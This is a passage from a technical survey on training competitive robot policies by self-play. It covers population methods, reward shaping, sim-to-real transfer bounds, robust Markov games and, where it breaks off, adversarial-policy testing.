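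3. Once the exploiter wins reliably, a frozen copy of it joins the pool and the exploiter starts again.

An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. If the main policy in rock-paper-scissors starts to play Paper too often, an exploiter that always plays Scissors will expose the weakness, even though it would lose to any opponent that always played Rock. Ordinary self-play rarely produces such exploiters because it keeps only policies that do well against sensible play.

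### Why weaknesses remain

The guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle assume exact best responses. Reinforcement learning can stop at a strategy that small changes don't improve, even if a very different one would do much better. If it failed to find Scissors in the second round of the double oracle example, nothing would seem to beat Paper, so the measured exploitability would be 0 while the true value was 1. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that PSRO has no guarantee of finding a good response in complex tasks.

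Opponents that learn together can also become too alike. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of players in a simulated laser tag game, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then matched players from different runs. On the smallest map, the two players' combined score fell from 30.4 with their usual partners to 20.0 with players from other runs, a loss of 34 percent. On another map, the loss was 72 percent. All the players had trained in the same way, so a human or a rival team's robot would presumably be even less familiar. The parallel version of PSRO cut the two losses to 5.5 and 15 percent.

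Finally, training gives little evidence of how a policy will handle situations that its training opponents never create. If a policy learns to respond only to equilibrium play, for example, an unusual opponent can steer the match into positions that equilibrium players avoid, where the policy has no practice. Lanctot and colleagues counter this by guaranteeing every stored policy a minimum share of the matches. With ten policies and their exploration setting of 0.4, each appears in at least 4 percent of matches, however weak it is. Gaps in a policy's practice can persist at very high levels of play, as later attacks on superhuman Go programs showed.

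### Larger populations and more randomness

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against a population of opponents closes these gaps. They trained one policy, the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then froze the protagonist and trained new adversarial policies against it. They measured how many training steps an adversarial policy needed to outscore the protagonist, which indicates how hard an attack is to train rather than exploitability in the strict sense.

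In laser tag, self-play policies trained for 25 million steps lost to attackers that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Training against a population of 80 opponents instead almost doubled the time attackers needed to train before they could win. But each opponent trained for as long as the protagonist, so this defense took 81 times as much computation as self-play. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies too. By then, attackers were doing worse on average against the self-play policies, probably because the attackers' training had become unstable.

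In a second game, one player must work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching an opponent who knows. Training against two opponents protected the policy as well as training against sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows. If so, robot sports with few tactics might need only a few training opponents. They tested only two simple simulated games, with 15 attackers for each kind of victim.

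Later results cast doubt on whether populations are necessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and a form of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and neural fictitious self-play did not outperform well-tuned self-play with general-purpose algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps.

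The explanation they favor is that earlier researchers tuned self-play badly, in particular by rewarding randomness too little. One of the algorithms that did well, magnetic mirror descent, shows how randomness helps:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t)\right\}.$$

Here q(a) is the expected payoff of action a. The term with α pulls the new policy toward a reference policy ρ, such as choosing uniformly at random, and the term with η keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

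Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. The best response is to play Paper every time, but the best response to that is Scissors, and the cycle starts again. With α set to 1, a uniform reference and no limit on the step, the formula gives Paper a probability of only 42 percent, Rock 33 and Scissors 25. If both players keep responding this way, their strategies spiral in toward playing each move a third of the time.

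This is a strong reason to try self-play with more randomness before resorting to PSRO. The evidence is weaker for robots, because the five games have few legal moves and are small enough to solve for exact best responses. The protection also depends on keeping the randomness at deployment. Engineers often switch it off to smooth a robot's movements, and Rudolph and colleagues note that deterministic policies are maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors.

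### Rewards for winning and rewards for technique

A reward given only for winning matches the designer's goal exactly, but an untrained policy may never earn it. For example, a simulated humanoid that can't walk will not score a penalty by accident. A *shaped* reward gives credit for intermediate achievements, such as staying upright or approaching the ball, so the policy has something to learn from at every step.

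Bansal and colleagues start with the shaped reward and phase it out:

$$r_t=\alpha_t\,s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R.$$

Here s_t is the shaped reward, and α_t falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first tenth of training. R, given at the final step T, is 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

Policies that received the shaped reward throughout training lost to those that stopped receiving it partway through. With the reward kept throughout, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the center, and the penalty taker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. The size of the rewards helps explain the sumo result. A humanoid earned 5 points per step for staying upright, so with a discount factor of 0.995, standing forever is worth up to 5/0.005, or 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win.

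*HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) instead teaches the skills in separate stages. It is an open benchmark for competitions between simulated robots of different types, with sumo, soccer and a game in which small tanks try to hit a drone. In sumo, a four-legged robot first learns to walk, and each type of robot then learns to push a block out of the ring. In the last stage, opponents replace the block and only the result counts. Unused inputs are set to zero in the early stages, so the same network can continue from one stage to the next.

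In that last stage, a team gains reward when an opponent leaves the ring and loses reward when one of its own robots does or when time runs out. The time penalty discourages stalling, but it applies to both teams, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. Bansal and colleagues penalized draws in the same way.

Peterson and colleagues trained wheeled rovers and four-legged robots against each other for as many as 10 billion steps. The rovers learned to attack their opponents' legs, and the four-legged robots learned to drag rovers out of the ring. Policies were scored by their win rate against a fixed early policy. Policies trained only against that fixed opponent also learned to beat it, so this win rate can't show that training against learning opponents makes a policy harder to exploit. All of the study's evidence comes from simulation, and it lists exploitability, matches between separately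 trained policies and transfer to hardware as future work.

### Varying the physics and the opponents together

Physical randomization and varied opponents need to occur in the same matches. The goalkeeper with slow motors saved 80 percent of evenly spread shots but none of those aimed at the outer 20 centimeters. If its simulator had varied the motors only against ordinary strikers, and added accurate strikers only when the motors were perfect, the keeper would never have practiced the combination that defeats it. The strikers also have to train against slow keepers, or training won't reward them for aiming at the outer 20 centimeters.

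The simplest approach is to choose the physics and the opponent independently at random for each match. Ten physics settings and ten opponents make 100 combinations, which can be too many for a policy that has just started training. In Bansal and colleagues' penalty shootout, policies did not learn to kick when the positions of the ball and players varied widely from the start. Policies trained without any variation could kick the ball from only one place. Starting with a little variation and gradually increasing it solved both problems.

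Training against opponents alone can make a policy somewhat more robust to physical disturbances. Bansal and colleagues took a humanoid trained in sumo, removed its opponent and pushed it with simulated wind, which was new to it. Under the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. Under the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. Walking practice involves no shoving, so the comparison favors the wrestler, but it suggests that contact with an opponent also trains balance.

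### Self-play at scale in driving

The largest experiment to combine varied physics with varied opponents is about driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (ICML 2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without recordings of human drivers. A single network with 6 million parameters controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world.

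Each road user had its own randomly drawn size, handling and reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. The network's input included the settings of the road user it controlled but not those of the others, so it had to cope with neighbors whose intentions were hidden from it.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The stated cost is less than $5 per million kilometers, so a full run costs under $8,000.

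Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks, and it outperformed the systems built specifically for each. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they attributed none to the policy. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five avoidable. Some of the collisions occurred because the scenario began with two road users overlapping. Both benchmarks use road layouts and traffic recorded in real cities, but simple driving models control the other vehicles.

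In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. For that test, the researchers reduced the noise and set every driver to put safety first, so the figure describes traffic made up entirely of careful copies of one policy and can't be compared directly with human accident rates. They state that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about physical driving have to wait for transfer to the real world.

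Later simulation studies indicate that scale alone does not explain the result. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, about a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. Even with the extra training, the policies still drove worse among cars that follow a standard traffic model than among copies of themselves. The paper credits Gigaflow's randomized rewards with overcoming this problem. That explanation fits the laser tag results, since policies that train only with their own kind come to depend on such partners.

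This kind of dependence is especially likely in driving because the game is not zero-sum. Two copies of a policy that meet at a narrow gap can settle on a mutually beneficial convention about who goes first, but a human driver may follow a different one. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies such divergence from human behavior as a main obstacle to deployment, and keeps self-play close to a model trained on human driving.

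*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports the same weakness in policies meant eventually for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed scenarios but scored lower than Gigaflow on benchmarks, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Every driver they trained with had a reason to avoid a crash, so they had little practice with drivers who would not give way.

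## What can be proved about transfer

Experiments show how a policy performed under the physics and against the opponents tested. A theorem can also cover untested cases, provided its assumptions hold on the real robot. Engineers can check some of those assumptions with measurements, but others concern every situation an opponent might create.

### How one-step errors grow

The *simulation lemma* bounds the gap between a policy's real and simulated returns. It measures one-step error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a shot clips the net 10 percent of the time in the simulator and 13 percent in reality, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.03.

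Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state and for every action, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Run the same policy in both worlds from the same start, and pair up the random events so that the two runs agree as often as possible. They separate with probability at most ε at each step, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most tε. Until then they earn the same rewards, and afterward they can differ by at most 1 per step. Over an episode of H steps, the difference is therefore at most

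$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the length of an episode roughly quadruples this bound. For discounted returns, the version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Errors in the reward do less harm because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

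The bound can be improved because two runs separate only once. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which never exceeds 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that grows sublinearly in ε and is tight, including its constants. The table compares the basic bound with one that uses 1 − (1 − ε)^t, for a robot acting 50 times a second with ε = 0.001.

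| Length of play | Largest possible return | Basic bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 200 seconds | 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

A one-step error of one in a thousand is harmless over a short rally, but over a few minutes the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Dann and colleagues conclude from results showing that such bounds are tight that a better proof won't help, so improvements have to come from how engineers fit the simulator.

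The lemma is pessimistic for most robots because it assumes that two runs never converge again after they diverge. A policy that corrects its errors often brings them back together. Total variation also doesn't depend on the size of an error. If a simulator predicts a single landing point for a ball and the real ball lands a millimeter away, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The bound by Dann and colleagues described earlier uses distance instead, but it requires the return to change smoothly with the state, and this fails at the edge of a table.

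The lemma requires the largest one-step error anywhere, but an engineer can measure these errors only on recorded play. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that uses the average error under the policy that collected the data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the data-collecting policy. A new opponent causes the same difficulty as a new policy.

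### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust MDP* includes the possible errors in the planning problem itself. It replaces the single transition rule P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, and scores a policy by its worst return over that set:

$$V_\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E^{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

If the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, the policy's real return cannot be lower than this value. To compute it, planners usually solve the robust Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the states that may follow it:

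$$v_\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_\pi(s')\Big].$$

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by crossing either one icy patch or two damp ones. In the simulator, it crosses the ice with probability 0.9 and each damp patch with probability 0.85, so the damp route succeeds with probability about 0.72. Measurements show only that the real probability is between 0.5 and 0.99 on ice and between 0.8 and 0.9 on each damp patch. The robust calculation works backward from the charger. The worst-case probability of success is 0.8 before the second damp patch, so it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before the first. The worst case for the icy route is 0.5, so the robust policy takes the damp route.

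In this calculation, nature chooses the grip separately at each patch. An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if, as here, nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. In the strictest form, called (s, a)-rectangular, nature also chooses separately for each action.

Assuming rectangularity adds no caution on the damp route, because poor grip is the worst case at both patches. It added a lot of caution for the robot described earlier that had to turn left and then right, because the grip that hurt one turn helped the other. Treating a parameter as rectangular therefore adds no caution if its worst value is the same in every state, which an engineer can check.

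Dropping rectangularity makes planning much harder. When one hidden parameter links many states, its worst-case value depends on how often the policy visits each state, so a planner can't work backward one state at a time. The solution of the Bellman equation may then differ from the true worst case. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, cite a proof that even evaluating one fixed policy becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. With 30 linked parameters that each take two values, trying every combination would mean evaluating the policy about a billion times.

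Most guarantees for solving robust MDPs also require a finite number of states, but a robot's position and velocity vary continuously. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for continuous states, assuming that nature picks a weighted mixture of a few simulators in each state. Their method needs only samples from those simulators, and halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The method also solves zero-sum Markov games, with the opponent in nature's place.

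A mixture of simulators may still leave out conditions that lie between them. Suppose a box slides 2 meters in simulation on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and 1 meter on one with 0.4. A mixture of these two simulators sends it either 2 meters or 1 meter, with some probability of each. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.3, it slides 1.33 meters, which no mixture of the two produces.

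### Domain randomization and memory

Although domain randomization does not optimize for the worst case, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that it can transfer well with no real data. They model it as a *latent MDP*: each episode takes place in a simulator drawn at random from a set, and the policy does not receive any label showing which one. They measure transfer by the gap between the best possible real return and the return of the trained policy:

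$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{real}}(\pi')-J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Suppose a robot earns a point for every step toward a target, and the wires to its left and right motors may be swapped. A policy without memory that assumes normal wiring earns nothing on a swapped robot, and one that picks a direction at random loses half the points on every robot. A policy with memory can try one direction and observe the result, so it loses only a point or two however long the episode lasts.

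Chen and colleagues show that the gap depends on how easily a policy can identify the real world in this way. The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Condition | How the gap grows with the horizon H | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set in which every two simulators clearly differ somewhere | log³H | About 4.6 times |
| A finite set with near-duplicates, or a smooth infinite set | √H | 10 times |
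| Some mistakes are impossible to recover from | H, in the worst case | 100 times |

In the first two rows, the gap per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. Both rows assume that the simulators have a bounded *diameter*, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within a fixed number of steps on average. Without this assumption, the robot may be unable to recover from a mistake it makes while exploring. For example, if the robot with uncertain wiring starts at the edge of a table, a wrong first move makes it fall and earn nothing for the rest of the episode.

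Engineers can check this condition fairly directly. KLASK and table tennis restart after every point, so a player who makes an early mistake loses a point or two, while a drone that crashes is out of the race. The definition also assumes that nobody is trying to prevent the recovery, but a rival may be.

The proof uses the fact that a learning algorithm is a policy with memory. Suppose some algorithm, placed in any one of M simulators, learns to control it while losing at most R points. The domain-randomized policy maximizes the average return over the M simulators, so its average loss is also at most R. Even if the whole loss fell on the simulator that matches reality, it would be at most M × R. With ten simulators and an R of 20 points, the bound is 200 points.

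That factor of M is a weakness when parameters vary continuously. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that the infinite-set result needs random draws to have a reasonable probability of landing close to the real world. If there are ten parameters, and a close match means that each falls in the same tenth of its range as the real value, only about one draw in ten billion is close enough.

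Hu and colleagues avoid the factor by analyzing training for minimax regret, which they call robust adversarial training. This training finds the policy with memory whose largest loss in any simulator is smallest. That loss can't exceed the learning algorithm's largest loss, so the loss in the real world is also at most about R, however many simulators there are.

Their theorem covers linear systems that the policy observes through noisy sensors:

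$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h+w_h,\qquad y_h=Cx_h+z_h.$$

Here x is the hidden state, u the action, y the observation, and w and z are random noise. The cost is quadratic in y and u. The gap grows no faster than √(δH), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and δ measures how complicated the set of simulators is. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, there is a set of simulators on which the gap grows at least as fast as √H. Over 10,000 steps, √H growth means an average gap of about 0.01 cost units per step, ignoring constant factors.

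The policy again needs memory, both to estimate the hidden state and to work out which system it is controlling. A short memory is enough in these systems because the influence of old observations fades geometrically. If it halves at every step, an observation ten steps old has about a thousandth of the influence of the newest one. This gives some theoretical support for policies that use a short history, such as the table tennis robot's policy, which uses eight readings, although a ball hitting a paddle isn't a linear system.

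The theorem assumes that the real system is stable with the motors off, so that disturbances die away. An engineer can test this by switching off the motors and pushing the machine. A pendulum balanced upright fails this test, and so does the cart in the H-infinity example, because it stays wherever a push leaves it. If a low-level controller already steadies the machine and every simulator includes that controller, the combined system may pass.

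In both theorems, the unknown conditions stay the same throughout the episode, so the policy can identify them once and exploit what it has learned. Neither theorem includes an opponent, and a human opponent can change tactics as soon as the robot adapts.

### Moving an equilibrium from simulation to reality

A different argument covers games. Suppose that for every pair of policies, the simulated and real returns differ by at most e. Let (π̂, ν̂) be a Nash equilibrium in the simulator. If the robot switches to any other policy π in the real game, then

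$$V_{\text{real}}(\pi,\hat\nu)\le V_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\hat\nu)+e\le V_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi,\hat\nu)+e\le V_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi,\hat\nu)+2e.$$

The first and last steps switch between the simulator and the real game, and each adds e to the bound. The middle step holds because π̂ is a best response to ν̂ in the simulator. Reversing the signs gives the same bound for the opponent. So neither player can gain more than 2e by deviating alone, which makes the pair a *2e-equilibrium* of the real game. The argument also works in general-sum games with any number of players if it is applied to each player's own return.

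In a zero-sum game, the value of the game differs by at most e between the simulator and the real robot, and π̂ secures at least the simulated value minus e on the real robot. Its exploitability there is therefore at most 2e. If training stopped early and π̂ is still exploitable in the simulator, the bound becomes 2e plus its exploitability in the simulator.

A robot guarding two entrances shows how this works. The table gives its simulated success rates.

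| | Attack on the left | Attack on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Guard right | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the robot guards left with probability p, its success rate is 0.3 + 0.6p against attacks on the left and 0.8 − 0.6p against attacks on the right. The two rates are equal at p = 5/12, so this is the equilibrium in simulation, with an expected success rate of 55 percent.

Suppose the real robot moves more slowly to the left, so that the top-left rate is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The largest error, e, is then 0.2. An attacker who notices goes left every time and holds the robot to

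$$0.7\times\tfrac{5}{12}+0.3\times\tfrac{7}{12}=0.467.$$

At the equilibrium of the real game, the robot would guard left half the time and secure a success rate of 0.5. It therefore loses 0.05 because the real game is harder than the simulated one, and another 0.033 because it plays the wrong mixture. The second loss is its exploitability, which is far below the limit of 0.4. A test against the simulator's equilibrium attacker, who picks each side half the time, would show a success rate of 0.508 and so understate the total loss.

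In the worst case, the loss can come close to the limit of 2e. Suppose a simulator rates a robot's two plans at 0.50 and 0.49, and each rating may be wrong by 0.1. The real rates could be 0.40 and 0.59, and the robot would then do 0.19 worse by choosing the plan with the higher rating.

For a game with many steps, e can be calculated from the simulation lemma. Fixing the opponent's policy turns the game into an ordinary MDP, so the lemma applies to every pair of policies if ε bounds the simulator's error for every joint action. With an ε of 0.001, e is about 5 points out of 100 in a two-second rally, and exploitability is at most 10. In a 20-second game, the upper bound on exploitability rises to about 735 points out of 1,000.

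An engineer can measure the four success rates in the guarding game by running each combination many times. A robot with a neural network policy has too many possible opponents to test them all, so any measured e covers only the opponents in the test.

In general-sum games, the theorem bounds how much a player can gain by deviating, but it does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow gap, training in a perfect simulator could lead to one equilibrium while drivers on a real road follow another.

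### Distributionally robust Markov games

Researchers have combined robust MDPs with games. In a *distributionally robust Markov game*, each player has its own uncertainty set 𝒫ᵢ, usually all dynamics within some distance ρᵢ of a nominal simulator, and judges a joint policy by its own worst case:

$$V_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P_i}V_i^{P}(\pi).$$

In a *robust Nash equilibrium*, no player can raise its own worst-case return by changing only its own policy. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a player gets at least its worst-case value if the real dynamics are in the set of dynamics it considers. This guarantee requires the other players to keep to the equilibrium, because the worst case covers only the dynamics.

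This matters against an opponent who knows the hardware. Suppose both sides in the guarding game know only that the top-left success rate is between 0.7 and 0.9. Each side plans for the rate that is worst for it, which is 0.7 for the robot and 0.9 for the attacker. At the robust equilibrium, the robot still guards left five times in twelve, because that mixture makes an attacker who plans for 0.9 indifferent between the two sides. An attacker who knows that the real rate is 0.7 can then hold the robot to 0.467, as before. Guarding left half the time would have guaranteed the robot 0.5 at any rate in the range.

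A designer who expects a well-informed opponent should therefore prefer a maximin policy that treats nature and the opponent as a single adversary. A robust equilibrium makes more sense in traffic, where other drivers also face uncertainty.

The example also indicates why robust equilibria are hard to compute. When the players plan for different rates, their payoffs no longer cancel, so even a zero-sum game loses the structure that makes it easy to solve. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards. PPAD-hard problems, like NP-hard ones, have no known efficient algorithm.

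Most recent work therefore looks for a *robust coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player can raise its worst-case return by ignoring the recommendations while the others follow them. This concept suits teams of robots and road traffic better than matches between rivals, who have no mediator.

### How many samples a robust game needs

The number of samples depends heavily on the number of joint actions. With ten actions each, two players have 100 joint actions and six players have a million. Suppose the learner can sample the next state from any state and joint action, as a simulator allows. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, who devised the fisherman example, proved a bound that grows with the number of joint actions. Wang replaces that number with A_max, the largest number of actions that any one player has:

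$$N_{\text{joint}}\approx\frac{S\,H^3D\prod_iA_i}{\eta^2},\qquad N_{\text{single}}\approx\frac{S\,H^5D^4A_{\max}}{\eta^4}.$$

Here S is the number of states, Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i, and η is the acceptable error in the equilibrium. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, where ρ is the radius of the smallest uncertainty set.

The new bound has higher powers of H, D and 1/η, so it is smaller only with enough players, and the earlier bound is better for two-player games. For example, with ten steps, a radius of 0.5, ten actions per player and an acceptable error of 1 point out of 10, the new method needs fewer samples when there are four or more players, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the acceptable error is 0.1 points, that threshold rises to six players.

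Dependence on the number of joint actions was hard to avoid because averaging over the other players' actions before taking the worst case can give the wrong value. Wang gives an example with two next states, worth 0 and 1, where nature can move up to half the probability from one to the other. The other players choose with equal probability between two actions, one leading to the bad state and the other to the good state. The worst-case values of these actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If the learner averages the outcomes first, it gets an even chance of each state, and nature can move all the probability to the bad one, giving a value of 0.

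Wang's method samples a batch of next states only for the joint action the players chose, and computes the worst case from that batch. With n samples, the average error is at most 1/(2√n) of the range of values, so 100 samples give an average error of at most 5 percent regardless of the number of states. All players use the same batch. Jiao and Li had avoided the problem by changing the uncertainty set so that in the worst case the game moves to its worst state with a fixed probability. Their bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts, which is 60 for six players.

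### Learning a robust game without a simulator

Players that learn only by playing in the nominal world face another obstacle, because the worst case may involve states that never occur there. Suppose a robot trains on a dry floor, and its uncertainty set includes a world where it has a 10 percent chance of sliding onto ice. However long it trains, it never finds out which actions are safe on ice.

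Farhat and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the players never approach a robust equilibrium. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a similar lower bound proportional to σHK, where σ is the size of the uncertainty set, H the horizon and K the number of episodes. With σ = 0.1 and H = 100, the average loss stays on the order of 10 points per episode.

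One solution is to assume that the worst state is worth nothing whatever the players do. Zheng and Lin suggest adding a "fail state" that gives no reward and has no exit. The players then don't need to learn how to act there, and the average regret falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√K. This assumption fits a drone that is out of the race after a crash, but it fits a humanoid less well if the humanoid falls often and should learn to get up.

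A team with a simulator can start some episodes on the ice. Similarly, the craft-robot researchers started training from states that their fast simulator never reached.

Farhat and colleagues show that even when every relevant state occurs during play, regret can grow as √(K∏Aᵢ), where K is the number of episodes and Aᵢ is the number of actions available to player i. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take 10,000 episodes with two players who have ten actions each, and 100 million with six such players.

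Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, prove a bound that contains a coefficient for how well errors measured in ordinary play predict errors in the worst case, instead of the number of states and joint actions. The result allows value functions such as neural networks, but the coefficient would be hard to estimate for a large network. The theorem also requires every worst-case state to be reachable in the nominal world. In simulated tests, their method withstood changes in the dynamics much better than its non-robust counterpart.

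### When the dynamics change every episode

A robot that keeps learning after deployment may meet an adversary that changes the dynamics from one episode to the next. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, study the extreme case in which the adversary can choose any dynamics for each episode. They compare the learner with the best single policy chosen in hindsight, and prove that over T episodes the regret can grow as

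$$\sqrt{(SA)^{H}\,T},$$

where A is the number of actions. Their algorithm achieves this rate and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The average regret per episode does eventually approach zero, but H is an exponent. With only two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)^H is about a million, so reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes on the order of 100 million episodes. At 50 steps a second, that is about eight months of continuous play. With 20 steps it is more than a million years.

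If success depends on ten choices in a row, as with a combination lock, and nothing during the episode shows whether the earlier choices were right, the learner has to try whole sequences. An adversary that controls the dynamics can scramble the clues that intermediate states would otherwise give.

The best policy in hindsight also needs memory here, for much the same reason as the robot with swapped wires. The dynamics differ between episodes, and earlier events in an episode can indicate which dynamics apply.

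Few real opponents control everything at every step. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) assume that the adversary controls the dynamics at only Λ fixed steps of each episode. The regret is then exponential in Λ rather than in the whole horizon. In the example with two states, two actions and ten steps, limiting the adversary to one step reduces the factor multiplying T under the square root from about a million to 3,200.

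Table tennis has roughly this structure, since the opponent affects the ball only on contact and the ball otherwise follows the same physics in every rally. But the theorem requires the adversarial steps to come at the same times in every episode, and a player can hit early or late. Schlisselberg and colleagues also have a method that does not require knowing which steps are adversarial, but it learns more slowly.

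These lower bounds depend on comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight. A designer can avoid them by choosing a more modest target, such as securing the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, that means breaking even against everyone, without trying to win as much as possible from each opponent's habits.

Hindsight can also be a misleading standard, because an opponent would have behaved differently if the robot had. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses *policy regret*, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy given the responses that this policy would have provoked. Its opponents respond to the learner's last m policies:

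$$PR(T)=\max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi^*}\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big)-V^{\pi^t}(g^t)\Big].$$

Here R_∞(π\*) is how the opponent behaves once the learner has used π\* for m episodes, and g^t is how the opponent actually behaved in episode t.

In the narrow-gap example, the robot car that always waits ends up earning 1 per encounter. Waiting is the best response to drivers who always go, so its ordinary regret is zero. If it had always gone and the drivers had learned to wait, it would have earned 3 per encounter, so its policy regret is 2. Avoiding that regret would have meant risking crashes.

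### Whether reality lies in the uncertainty set

Chen et al. and Hu et al. both assume that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly. The guarantees for robust MDPs and robust games similarly require the real dynamics to lie in the uncertainty set. No theorem can establish that they do, because this is a fact about a particular machine.

Engineers usually build the set from recorded data or by varying a simulator's parameters. Recordings of the real robot can show that the set is too small. If every simulator in the set gives the motors between 80 and 120 percent of their nominal strength, and the real robot accelerates as if its motors had 70 percent, the robot is outside the set. Recordings that stay within the range are weaker evidence that the set is large enough, because they cover only the situations someone recorded, which may not include contact with an opponent.

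Training on a wide range of simulators doesn't help if they vary the wrong parameters. If none of KlaskTron's early simulators included the motor delay, the real robot was outside the set of simulators, so the domain-randomization theorem did not apply.

Making the set larger can reduce what the robot secures against a best-responding attacker. The table shows this amount in the guarding game for different values of the lowest top-left success rate that the designer allowed for.

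| Lowest rate allowed for | Success rate the designer expects to secure | Secured if the real rate is 0.7 | Secured if the real rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.467 | 0.383 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

A designer who allows for 0.5 when the real rate is 0.7 gives up 7.5 percentage points in every match. One who allows for 0.7 when the real rate is 0.5 secures only 0.40 instead of the 0.50 they expected. Choosing between the rows requires sending attackers to the left entrance and counting how often the robot stops them. Even then, a later attacker may find an approach that the tested ones never tried.

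## Attacking the policy before deployment

Engineers can look for a policy's weaknesses before a real opponent finds them by training an opponent solely to beat the finished policy and measuring how often that opponent wins. Researchers call the trained opponent an *adversarial policy* and the policy under attack the *victim*.

### The test procedure

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this kind of attack with simulated robots. A full test goes as follows:

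1. Freeze the victim, with the settings it will have in deployment.
2. Train an opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for winning. Repeat this from several random starting points and keep the best opponent.
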